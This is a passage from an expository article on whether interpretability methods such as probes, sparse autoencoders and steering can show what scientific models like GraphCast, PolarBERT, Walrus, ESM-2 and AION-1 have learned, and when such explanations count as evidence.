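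A powerful probe may compute the quantity itself from raw data preserved in the representation. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its performance on the real task minus its performance on the arbitrary one. According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), linear probes tend to be more selective than flexible ones, which is a good reason to start with them. But as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the quantity is absent, because it may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

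The choice of quantity to probe for also matters. Internò and colleagues, who probed the orbit network, also tested networks that predict the motion of gases. They probed for the total internal energy in a simulation of turbulent gas. Under conditions outside the training range, the best network's probe correlated at 0.83 with the true value, compared with 0.32 for a linear regression on the raw data.

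This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because in that simulation the energy is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the region, and pressure is one of the network's inputs. The network could have passed the pressure through without learning anything about energy. The regression on raw data was also a weak baseline, because it had to learn a separate weight for every point in the grid, while the probe used the same weights everywhere.

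Researchers can also read out a whole weather map instead of a single quantity. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues did this for GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026). Each model has a decoder that turns the last layer's representation into a forecast. For every earlier layer, the team trained a linear map plus a constant to convert that layer's representation into a form the decoder can use. They could then see roughly what the forecast would have been if the model had stopped at that layer.

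All three models made broad changes in their early layers and added finer detail later. Large-scale winds and pressures were in physical balance from the start, while smaller-scale ones came into balance gradually. With all 16 processing layers skipped, GraphCast's first and last steps still cut the error for most variables to between 30% and 70% of the error from assuming that the weather will not change. A developer could use such maps to find the layer where a forecast goes wrong, but the maps do not show which calculation in that layer is responsible.

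### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to choose a quantity before they train a probe. They can find candidate quantities without labels by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network, on the model's representations.

Reading the representation one number at a time rarely works, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers. A representation can have many more useful directions than numbers, provided only a few are active at once. The SAE learns a large set of directions and describes each representation *v* using only a few of them.

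First, an encoder gives every direction a score, and the top-k rule keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

*a* = TopK(*W*(*v* − *b*))

Here *W* is a table of learned weights and *b* is a learned offset. The decoder then adds up the directions *d*₁, *d*₂, … *d*ₙ, each multiplied by its score:

*v̂* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ + *b*

Training adjusts *W*, *b* and the directions to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖*v* − *v̂*‖², the squared distance between the original and its rebuilt version. Each direction is a feature, and its score is that feature's activation.

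In a simple example, a representation has two numbers, *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and the SAE has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If *b* is zero and the encoder scores each direction by its overlap with *v*, the scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With *k* = 1, the SAE keeps only the third direction, and 1 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds *v* exactly. Using the original axes would require both numbers, since keeping only the larger would give (0, 0.8), with a loss of 0.36.

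With *k* = 2, this simple encoder would also keep the second direction and rebuild (0.6, 1.6). This is badly wrong because the directions overlap and the encoder counts their shared part twice. Training avoids this by adjusting the encoder's weights separately from the directions.

The third direction in the example could stand for one physical phenomenon, or for two that always occurred together in the training data in the ratio 3 to 4. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the loss does not distinguish between them. Researchers need evidence from outside the SAE to determine which interpretation is correct.

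### Cyclones in a weather model

MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs on GraphCast, which predicts the global weather six hours ahead and can run repeatedly on its own output to forecast further ahead. It represents the atmosphere at 40,962 points around the globe, with 512 numbers at each point. The researchers ran it on 40 years of past weather and collected 2.39 billion of these sets of 512 numbers from the eighth of its 16 layers. Their main SAE had 4,096 features, of which 32 could be active at each point. They added a small penalty to the loss to discourage features that never became active.

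Some features tracked the time of day or the season, and others tracked rainfall, deserts or rainforests. To find features that tracked cyclones, the researchers used maps on which volunteers had marked the storms of 2019–2021. For each feature, they trained a probe to predict, from that feature's activation alone, whether a point was inside a cyclone.

The researchers scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of flagged points that are in a cyclone with the share of cyclone points that the probe flags. If both shares are a half, F1 is 0.5. The best feature scored 0.48, although points outside cyclones outnumbered those inside by about 10,000 to one. The best of GraphCast's own 512 numbers scored only 0.01.

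The SAEs were less useful for other kinds of weather. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single number already scored 0.30, better than one of the SAEs and not far behind the others. No feature in any SAE matched atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary pressure system obstructs the usual airflow, and the best score was 0.1.

Two features appeared to follow the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic, although sea ice is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. GraphCast may have inferred it from other variables, but sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, so any seasonal feature at the poles would follow it to some degree. MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, and that SAE produced seasonal features too, because the seasonal cycle is already in the weather data. They make no causal claim about the ice.

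Other features were active in the pattern of GraphCast's internal grid, often with no relation to the weather. Those features reflect how the engineers laid out the model. Researchers who didn't know the grid might mistake such a pattern for an unknown atmospheric phenomenon.

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether the cyclone result depended on one particular sparse autoencoder (SAE). They trained five SAEs at each of GraphCast's 16 layers, differing only in their random starting point, and compared their features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. At the eighth layer, the best feature's typical F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five SAEs. The individual features differed, but each SAE spread the storm's position over several features, some of which also followed its pressure pattern.

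They also found that in the deeper layers, the best feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later more closely than its current position. That fits GraphCast's task, since the deeper layers should be closer to the forecast.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists this instability between training runs as a known problem, along with features that never activate and concepts that split across several features. Splitting may explain why MacMillan and Ouellette found cyclones more easily with 2,048 or 4,096 features than with 16,384. A larger SAE might have separate features for Atlantic hurricanes and Pacific typhoons, neither of which matches all cyclones.

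GraphCast's SAE works point by point, so each feature comes with a map. An SAE that takes in a whole image from an instrument gives each feature a single number, which shows that something is present but not where. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) reports that an ordinary SAE kept switching to different features as a handwritten digit moved across a picture. The paper's version gives each feature its own map and kept the same features throughout, but it was tested on everyday images, not scientific ones.

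### Steering

A feature can match cyclones perfectly even if the model never uses it in the forecast. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the representation while the model is running and see what happens to the forecast.

The simplest way is to add a direction to the model's internal representation of an example. Researchers run the model on two groups of examples, such as flows with and without a vortex, and average the representations in each group. The difference between the averages is a direction *d*. They run the model on a new example, replace its representation *v* with *v* + *cd*, where *c* sets the strength, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If vortices appear in the output, the direction affects them. But *d* contains everything that differs between the two groups, so if the flows with vortices were also faster, adding *d* may change the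 speed as well. A simulator helps because researchers can use it to generate both groups at the same speed.

MacMillan and Ouellette steered GraphCast by scaling its cyclone feature. If the feature has activation *a* and direction *d*, multiplying *a* by 1 + γ is the same as adding γ*ad* to the representation. The change is therefore largest where the feature is most active and zero where it is inactive. They left unchanged the part of the representation that the SAE could not reconstruct, so reconstruction errors did not affect the forecast.

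Researchers ran ten-day forecasts starting from Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, making one feature in a weather model 5%, 10% or 50% stronger or weaker at every step. Stronger activation gave higher winds and lower central pressure, and weaker activation did the reverse. The storm kept roughly the same path and still died out over land, except at +50%, where it intensified without limit.

They then checked the altered forecasts against physical laws, including the conservation of mass. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward pull of the pressure should approximately balance the effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

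*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *v*²/*r* + *fv*

In this equation, *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* the distance from the eye, *v* the wind speed around it, *g* gravity and *f* a factor for the Earth's rotation. The researchers used the equation to calculate the wind from the pressure, then compared the result with the wind in the forecast. The two agreed well for moderate changes, so the feature had altered wind and pressure together in the proportion the equation requires.

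This is much stronger evidence than the F1 score because it shows that the feature affects the forecast. It is weaker evidence that the feature itself encodes how wind and pressure are related, because GraphCast's later layers might turn many kinds of disturbance into plausible weather, as the researchers note. Scaling an unrelated feature by the same amount could test this, but they report no such comparison.

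### Steering a fluid surrogate

Timing is harder to steer than strength, which can be turned up or down. When a fluid flows past a cylinder, swirls break away from alternate sides at a regular rhythm. A surrogate may predict the right swirls but gradually fall out of step with the real flow. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California tried to correct this without retraining the surrogate.

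The team's SAE turned the surrogate's 128 numbers at each point into 1,024 features, using a penalty on the total activation instead of the top-k rule. The team looked for pairs of features that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine. Rotating the pair (cos ω*t*, sin ω*t*) by an angle φ gives (cos(ω*t* + φ), sin(ω*t* + φ)), which is the same oscillation shifted in time. Adding a constant only moves the oscillation's centre.

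In the test, the team tried to shift the flow by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. They applied the same kind of rotation to the SAE features, to the raw numbers and to principal components, which describe the data along uncorrelated directions. They also tried three simpler edits of individual SAE features.

| Edit | Squared error removed |
|---|---|
| Rotating pairs of SAE features | 26.1% |
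| Rotating pairs of principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotating pairs of raw numbers | 4.1% |
| Adding a constant to SAE features | 0.0% |
| Scaling SAE features | −118.6% |
| Holding SAE features constant | −494.1% |

The ranking of the three rotations supports the idea that SAE features separate the swirls from the rest of the flow better than the alternatives do. Hu and colleagues also conclude that simple edits do not work on oscillating flows, but their scaling result is hard to interpret. They let an optimizer choose the scaling factors, and factors of 1 would have changed nothing and scored 0%. The score of −118.6% suggests that the optimizer failed or had a different objective.

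Even the best correction was modest. It reduced the typical error from about 1.15 to 0.99 times the size of the target velocities, while predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1. The target was the surrogate's own output shifted in time, not a measurement, and the team chose the settings on the same flow they used for the final test. They present the work as a proof of concept on one type of flow and one time shift.

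### Models that people can read

Researchers can avoid some of the work of interpreting a trained model by choosing one whose parts have a meaning from the start. The most readable kind is a formula, and symbolic regression can search for one that fits a table of measurements without using a neural network.

A related method, SINDy, starts from a list of candidate terms and looks for a few that add up to the observed rate of change. For a falling object, the candidates might be a constant, the speed *v* and its square. If the data give *dv*/*dt* = 9.8 − 0.02*v*², a physicist recognises gravity and air resistance, and can predict the speed at which the object will stop accelerating. If *v*² were not on the list, the method would return the best combination of the remaining terms without indicating that the right one was missing. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that an SAE has a similar aim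 but learns its list from the network's representations.

Symbolic regression can also summarise what a probe has read from a network. For the turbulent gas, Internò and colleagues obtained *E* ≈ 1.48*P*, very close to the true relation, *E* = 1.5*P*. In the supernova simulation, where the probe had failed, symbolic regression still returned a short formula, *E* ≈ 0.35 − 0.06/(*P* + 0.2). A formula can be short and easy to read but wrong, so it needs testing on new data like any other prediction.

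Many systems are too complicated for a single formula. In a physics-structured network, developers write the known physics into the model and let it learn the rest. For example, a network might predict only a particle's potential energy *V*, while ordinary code calculates the force as −*dV*/*dx*. Researchers can plot *V* and compare it with theory, and the force will conserve energy whatever the network learns. If the real system loses energy to friction, this model cannot represent that loss, however much it is trained.

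The learned part of a model can remain hard to interpret even when the model has physics built in. NeuralGCM, a weather model, combines conventional equations for the flow of air with neural networks for processes such as cloud formation. Higgs and colleagues reported that its gradients still showed noise between levels of the atmosphere.

Posner and colleagues argue that methods such as SAEs interpret the model, not the world. MacMillan and Ouellette are more hopeful, and suggest that if researchers can extract insight from the large opaque models they use for prediction, they may no longer need small readable models as well. So far, the features they can interpret in GraphCast correspond to things meteorologists already knew, such as cyclones, seasons and bands of rain. This makes the features easy to check, but leaves open whether the same methods can reveal a mechanism nobody has thought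 to look for.

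## When does an explanation of a model count as evidence?

GraphCast's cyclone feature could support three claims: that people can read a storm's position from the model's internal numbers, that the model uses those numbers to make its forecast, and that what the model has learned about storms is true of real storms. An explanation may establish one of these claims without the others.

To show that people can read a concept from a model, researchers have to find it again in new examples and rule out that they are reading another quantity that varies with it. To show that the model uses the concept, they have to steer it and find that this changes the output more than steering something unrelated does. Both results describe the model rather than nature, so a scientific claim still needs evidence from outside the model, such as a new measurement or, in mathematics, a proof.

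Protein language models are an example of how much the first two claims can differ. These networks learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as text models learn from sentences. Their attention weights set how strongly each position in a sequence influences the calculation at the others. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports that up to 63% of the strongest weights connected amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review cautions that this does not prove the model relies on the protein's structure to make its predictions.

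A program can use a false concept, as A-Lab's software may have done when it matched the lab's products to ordered crystal structures.

### A neutrino detector and its model

The most careful attempt so far to distinguish these claims concerns IceCube, an array of light sensors frozen into the Antarctic ice. When a neutrino interacts in or near the ice, it can produce charged particles that give off a faint flash. Physicists work out where the neutrino came from by looking at which sensors recorded light, when, and how much.

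PolarBERT is a foundation model for these data. Its input is a list of pulses, each with a sensor, an arrival time, an electric charge that measures the amount of light, and a flag that marks "auxiliary" pulses. The detector did not fully record these pulses because no neighbouring sensor on the same cable detected light within a microsecond, and they are more likely to be noise. PolarBERT's developers pretrained it to predict hidden sensors and the total charge, then fine-tuned it with a head that estimates the neutrino's direction. The model condenses each event into 256 numbers, which are the direction head's only input.

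In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on these 256 numbers. Their main autoencoder had 1,024 features, of which about 16 were active in a typical event. All the events were simulated, so the team knew each neutrino's true direction.

They divided a million events into five sets that did not overlap:

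| Share of events | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 75% | Training the SAE |
| 10% | Choosing its settings, without physical labels |
| 7% | Finding candidate features |
| 6% | Testing the candidates |
| 2% | Interventions |

The separation matters because the feature that scores best out of 1,024 on one set of events usually does so partly by chance. Its score on fresh events is not inflated in this way.

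The team called an event clean if auxiliary pulses made up less than 5% of both its pulses and its charge. They scored each feature by its AUROC, the probability that it is more active in a randomly chosen clean event than in a randomly chosen event dominated by auxiliary pulses. The best feature scored 0.91 on fresh events, compared with 0.5 for chance.

Clean events also tend to be brighter, so a feature could score highly just by tracking brightness. The researchers therefore matched clean and auxiliary events with similar charge, pulse counts and directions, and scored the features again. The best feature fell to 0.79 but still passed. Another candidate had looked just as promising by one measure, since clean events were about 15 times as common among its strongest activations as in the whole sample, but it scored 0.51 on the matched events. The best feature also separated bright clean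 events from dim clean ones, so the team named it the bright-clean feature.

Because features vary between training runs, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained three more SAEs. A bright-clean feature appeared in all four SAEs and passed every check in three. A feature for auxiliary-dominated events passed in only one SAE and had no counterpart in another. When the team added artificial auxiliary pulses to the raw events, the bright-clean feature became less active and the auxiliary feature became more active, as their names would suggest.

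No feature in these SAEs, which were trained on PolarBERT's last layer, tracked an event's depth in the detector. When the team trained an SAE on the second layer instead, one feature tracked depth with an AUROC of 0.99. A concept's absence from one SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### One feature and two heads

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then tested whether the direction head used the features they had found. They set a feature to zero, rebuilt the 256 numbers from the remaining features and passed them to the head. Removing the bright-clean feature raised the error by 0.03°, about as much as removing unrelated features that were active equally often. For scale, replacing all 256 numbers with their averages moved the estimated direction by 56°. Removing 194 features that were more active in cleaner events had no effect, nor did copying activations from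 clean events into auxiliary ones or the other way round.

Removing one feature, whose average activation rose with an event's brightness, increased the direction error by 11° to 15°. Amplifying the feature also increased the error. The team concludes that the feature helps keep the representation in its normal range and does not act as a brightness signal. These two results alone would not establish that, because a head that used brightness would also do worse when given a false value. Better evidence is that the feature barely distinguished bright individual events from dim ones, with an AUROC of 0.53.

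Estimating direction does not obviously require information about whether an event is clean, but predicting the size of the error does. The researchers trained a head to predict log(1 + error in degrees) from the same 256 numbers, without changing the rest of the model, and then repeated the interventions.

| Features removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
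| Bright-clean feature | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 features more active in clean events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 features more active in auxiliary events | −0.01° | −0.09 |

An increase of 0.31 would raise a predicted error from 10° to 14°, and an increase of 0.78 would raise it to 23°. The signs make physical sense, because an event that seems less clean should be harder to reconstruct. All three effects on the new head appeared with all four SAEs.

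When several heads share one representation, whether the model uses a concept depends on which head is being tested. A laboratory that shows its particle-identification head ignores detector noise has learned little about whether its energy head does the same. The pretrained model encoded total charge slightly more accurately than the fine-tuned one, which suggests that fine-tuning can erase useful information.

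The uncertainty head also helped identify reliable direction estimates. Half of all the estimates were wrong by more than 51°, so physicists would want to keep only the events with reliable ones. When the team kept the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error, the median error was 3.2°. When they kept the brightest 20%, the best selection using a single detector observable, it was 20.2°.

A plain linear probe, trained on the same 256 numbers to tell large errors from small ones, reached 3.4°, so this improvement is not evidence that the SAE was needed. A single observable is also a weak baseline. A classifier that combined five quantities, such as total charge and pulse count, separated the worst quarter of direction estimates from the best with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.93 for the new head. The head would probably still beat such a classifier, but by less than the gap between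 3.2° and 20.2°. The SAE adds knowledge of what the head depends on, which could help a physicist judge a selection made on real data, where nobody knows the true directions.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues present the result as a positive control, a test of the method on a question with a known answer, because physicists already expected bright, clean events to be easier to reconstruct. They have good evidence that people can read the concept from PolarBERT and that one head uses it. Whether the head's error estimates hold for real neutrinos depends on how well the simulation describes the ice and the noise, and nobody has tested that yet.

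### A high correlation among 22,528 features

Searches through larger sets of features are harder to interpret. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) studied Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter foundation model that the research group Polymathic AI trained on simulations of 19 physical systems. They chose one of the simplest systems, shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained on a middle layer of Walrus, had 22,528 features.

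Nobody can inspect that many by eye, so they ranked the features against a known physical quantity called enstrophy:

ℰ = ∫ |ω|² *dx*

Here ω is the vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point, so ℰ is large when the flow rotates a lot. For one simulation, they summed each feature's activation over the whole flow at every time step and compared the sums with the enstrophy using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the time steps have the same order in both series. The top feature had a correlation of 0.85.

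Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values in time 100 times and recalculated the correlations to see what chance would produce. Only 1% of the shuffled correlations were above 0.30. The top feature's correlation was well above 0.30, but about 10% of all the features, or roughly 2,250, also exceeded it. (The caption of one graph gives 6%, which would still be more than 1,300.) They concluded that correlation with enstrophy is not enough to pick out the features that matter.

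Part of the problem is that the search covers 22,528 features. Even if none of them were related to enstrophy, about 1%, or 225, would pass a threshold set this way. With 100 independent time steps, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 1/√99, or 0.1, so the largest of 22,528 would typically be around 0.4, well above the threshold. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore be a real finding if the researcher had tested only one feature, but not if it was the highest among all of them.

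Luck of this kind cannot explain a correlation of 0.85. A more likely cause is that the time steps are not independent. A flow changes gradually, so its enstrophy and almost all its other properties drift smoothly up or down. A feature that tracked only the time since the start would correlate perfectly with any quantity that rises steadily. Shuffling destroys this drift, which makes 0.30 too low a threshold for series that change smoothly. For a stricter comparison, researchers could shift the whole enstrophy series forward or back in time, keeping its order intact. They could also choose a feature in one simulation and test it in others where enstrophy follows a different course.

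Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also looked at other simulations, mapping where in the flow the top features were active. Early on, at step 15, the same features were active in similar regions of two simulations with different viscosities. The regions were no longer similar at later steps, and in a third simulation even the top features formed no clear pattern.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also compared Walrus's forecasts with the original simulation. People could not see a difference one step ahead, but the energy spectrum, which gives the energy in the flow at each length scale, showed that Walrus put too little energy into medium-sized structures and too much into small ones. This check needed no access to the model's internals, and they could not clearly connect the error to particular features.

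Their study covered only one layer and one SAE configuration and included no interventions, so it is not good evidence that Walrus lacks the physics of shear flow. It does show how easily a large search can produce a persuasive picture. Someone who saw only the top feature at step 15 could reasonably have thought that Walrus had learned about vortices.

### New findings from interpreted models

Biologists have gone furthest in using interpretations to learn something new, partly because they have large databases to check them against. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model, and compared the resulting features with Swiss-Prot, a database of expert labels for the functional parts of proteins. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched a known concept such as a binding site, compared with at most 46 of the model's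 own neurons. When they repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, none of the features matched these concepts, though hundreds matched single types of amino acid, which are present in the input.

Features that match existing labels are rediscoveries, so the more interesting cases are features that become active where there is no label. One of these follows the Nudix box, a short pattern that recurs in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active in a protein that Swiss-Prot did not list as having a Nudix box, but a second database, InterPro, did list a Nudix motif for that protein. Simon and Zou found a similar gap for a domain of protein-cutting enzymes. In both cases, the information was missing from Swiss-Prot but already known elsewhere, much as A-Lab's compounds were missing from its platform's data. Simon and Zou also proposed binding sites in bacterial enzymes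 that had no such labels, and these have yet to be tested experimentally.

Laboratory measurements are a harder test than a second database. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, used assays that measure how mutations affect a protein. The protein lost more function when a mutation silenced a labelled feature at more positions. The researchers had not used those measurements to find the features.

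Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, used laboratory data to choose features but held some back for testing. They had stability measurements for 412 protein domains, the parts of proteins that fold independently, and used 70% of the domains to select 1,404 of 40,960 features. On the remaining domains, which had quite different sequences, predictions from those features had a median correlation of 0.61 with the measured stability. The unmodified model scored 0.43 over all 412 domains, but it had not been given any stability data. The gain is therefore evidence that the features contain information about stability, and weaker evidence that this is the best way to extract it. Hou and colleagues also designed domains to be more stable, but evaluated them only by computer.

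The boldest claim of discovery is in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), which examines how a model detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The model, Prima Mente's Pleiades, has seven billion parameters and was trained on DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the team expected detection to depend mainly on methylation. Instead, an attribution method traced most of the classifier's performance to nine SAE features, all strongly correlated with fragment length.

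Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths and contained no part of Pleiades. The team chose 11 of 2,478 quantities using data from 81 people, then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study.

| Information used by the classifier | AUROC on 25 new people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
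| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Testing on a separate group makes this more than an interpretation of Pleiades, since 11 quantities picked from 2,478 would almost certainly fit the original 81 people well. But the intervals overlap too much for the test to establish that fragment length works better than methylation. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect something other than the disease. For example, if patients' blood had sat longer before processing than other people's, the fragments might differ for that reason alone. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. "Promising lead" would fit the evidence better until results are available from the larger studies now under way.

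Other researchers have been more cautious. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) found that an SAE could recover traits biologists already knew, such as the fins of fish and the markings that distinguish butterfly subspecies, without labels for them. They describe the search for unknown traits as future work. Onkar Gujral, who has applied SAEs to protein models, expects biologists to learn new biology this way once the models are much more powerful, according to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*.

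Mathematics has the clearest successes because a proof settles whether a conjecture is true, however anyone arrived at it. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from theorists at universities and national laboratories including Fermilab and Argonne, gives two examples. Mathematicians used AI to find an unexpected link between different properties of knots and then proved it. In string theory, researchers interpreted neural networks trained on mathematical data and formed conjectures that led to rigorous theorems.

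### Interpreting the model or the world

Posner and colleagues object that these methods interpret the model and not the world, because training optimizes a network to predict well, not to organize what it learns into mechanisms. They accept that sparse autoencoders have recovered real biological concepts from protein models, but think the method has failed too often elsewhere to be relied on for this.

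Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mainly store patterns that evolution has preserved together, rather than the physics of how proteins fold. A feature can therefore mark binding sites correctly without containing any information about why a molecule binds there.

People who use these methods for discovery reply that they do not need the model to contain the mechanism. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as "studying the model to study the biology". Goodfire calls its approach "hypothesis triage", meaning that the model helps scientists decide what to test first. For example, good results on enough new patients would validate the fragment-length classifier, even if the attribution method was wrong about what Pleiades relied on.

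This is a good reply, but much of the objection still holds. The interpretation supplies a candidate hypothesis, and the evidence comes from testing it. The interpretation's usefulness therefore depends on what each test costs and how often the candidates pass, as with a model that proposes new materials. These studies give little idea of the pass rate, because Simon and Zou describe individual successes and Goodfire followed only one lead. Fragment length was also already an active subject in cancer detection, so a researcher might have tried it for Alzheimer's without interpreting a model. To settle how useful interpretation is, researchers would need to compare leads from a model's features with the same number of leads from a conventional statistical search of the same data.

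The objection is much weaker when a scientist only wants to know whether to rely on a model, because that question is about the model itself. If Pleiades had been detecting how long the blood samples had sat, a correct explanation of the model would have given a hospital enough reason not to use it, even if the explanation revealed no new biology.

Fleming and colleagues want to train large multimodal models on experimental physics data, then search the models for features that any good theory would have to reproduce. The search would cover far more than 22,528 features, and particle physics has no equivalent of Swiss-Prot, the curated protein database, for patterns that nobody has named. The teams would have to set aside some of the data before training, since a feature tested on the model's training data may only describe quirks of that dataset.

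## What becomes harder when a model combines several kinds of data?

Most of the models described so far, such as GraphCast and PolarBERT, take in one kind of data. Scientists combine several kinds because each instrument misses things that others detect, and because two independent measurements that agree are more convincing than one. A multimodal model can lose this second advantage because it returns a single answer, and nobody can tell from that answer whether the model used all the data, whether the different kinds of data agreed, or whether the answer came from the data at all.

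### Encoding, aligning and fusing

An image is a grid of brightness values and a spectrum is a list of intensities at different wavelengths, so a network must convert both into a common form before it can process them together. Most multimodal models use tokens, which are codes or short lists of numbers that each stand for one piece of the input.

*AION-1* (Parker, Lanusse and colleagues, 2025) describes an astronomy model that combines 39 modalities, including images, spectra and single quantities such as a star's brightness. Each type of data has its own encoder. The one for spectra resamples every spectrum onto a grid of 8,704 wavelengths and compresses it into 273 tokens, each chosen from 1,024 possible codes. For single quantities, a fixed rule replaces the neural network and sorts the values into 1,024 bins that hold equal shares of the data.

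Alignment means teaching the network which tokens from different modalities belong together. Contrastive training uses matching and non-matching pairs to adjust the network until the matching ones have similar representations. *Machine Learning to Foundation Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in nanophotonics, gives the example of MOCLIP, which learned to match the shapes of 466,537 patterned silicon surfaces to their measured spectra. The two sets of representations may still not line up, and *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (Zhao and Ting, 2026) calls the remaining mismatch the modality gap.

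Contrastive training rewards a network only for encoding what the modalities share. A galaxy's image shows which way its long axis points on the sky, but its spectrum does not, so a network could match every image to its spectrum without encoding that direction. Parker and colleagues list this among the limitations of earlier astronomy models. They trained AION-1 to predict hidden tokens from any of an object's modalities, so it has to learn both how the modalities are related and what is particular to each.

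Fusion is the step that combines the modalities. In late fusion, a separate model for each modality makes a prediction, and a final step merges the predictions. In early fusion, one network takes in the tokens from all the modalities together and can find patterns that exist only in the combination. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (2026) treats the best stage for fusion as an open question. Late fusion makes the result easier to check, because a scientist can compare the separate predictions.

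AION-1 fuses its modalities early and accepts any subset of them. Parker and colleagues used it to estimate the redshift of one galaxy, which measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the galaxy's light. Given only the brightness in four colours, the model returned widely scattered estimates. Adding an image narrowed them, and adding a detailed spectrum determined the value almost exactly.

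### What encoding can lose

Yang and colleagues warn that encoding can reduce measurements to "approximate visual patterns". Developers rescale inputs because networks train better on values of similar magnitude, but this makes units and absolute size easy to lose. If they divide each spectrum by its median, the spectra of a bright star and a faint one can become identical. AION-1 avoids this by storing the median as a separate token. An energy of 4 millielectronvolts corresponds to a frequency of about 1 terahertz, so a network that receives only the numbers, without their units, could confuse the spectra of two quite different magnets.

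A wave has a phase, its position in the cycle, as well as an amplitude. Two waves of amplitude 1 add up to a wave of amplitude 2 if they are in step, and cancel if they are half a cycle apart. An encoder that keeps only the amplitudes stores the same pair of numbers, (1, 1), in both cases. In ptychography, phase is much of what researchers try to recover.

Compression can lose sharp spectral lines because it best preserves whatever takes up most of the data. Each of AION-1's spectrum tokens covers about 32 points. Suppose a spectrum of 8,704 points contains a line that is five points wide and rises three standard deviations above the rest. An encoder that erased the line but reproduced everything else perfectly would lose 5 × 3² = 45 units of squared variation out of 8,704, and would still have an *R*² of 0.995. AION-1's spectrum encoder scored 0.994, so the overall score could not reveal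 such a fault. There is no sign that the encoder erases lines, and for one star the full model predicted their positions, widths and heights well. A laboratory that identifies materials by narrow peaks should measure the error at the peaks.

Instruments also differ in resolution. Interpolating a coarse and a fine spectrum onto the same grid gives them the same number of points but adds no detail, so a network might treat the smoothness of the coarse one as a property of the star. AION-1 therefore attaches a learned instrument label to every token. It also gives less weight to errors in noisy pixels when training its encoders.

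Zhao and Ting describe a conflict that no encoder can resolve for every use. Discarding all traces of the instrument makes it easier to apply a model to data from another instrument, but a later user may need those traces to estimate the noise.

Few objects have been measured in every way, so a model must also handle missing data. Zeros used to fill gaps can be confused with real measurements of zero brightness, so AION-1 also records which image channels are empty. *Searching the Pareto Front* (2026) describes MOSAIC, a cosmology model trained with whole modalities hidden to prepare it for gaps. Neither method helps if the gaps follow a pattern. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that matching objects across surveys may favour bright, isolated ones, so AION-1 may have learned how modalities relate from an unusual sample. The same problem would arise at a laboratory that gave neutron beam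 time only to the most promising samples.

### A model that ignores one of its inputs

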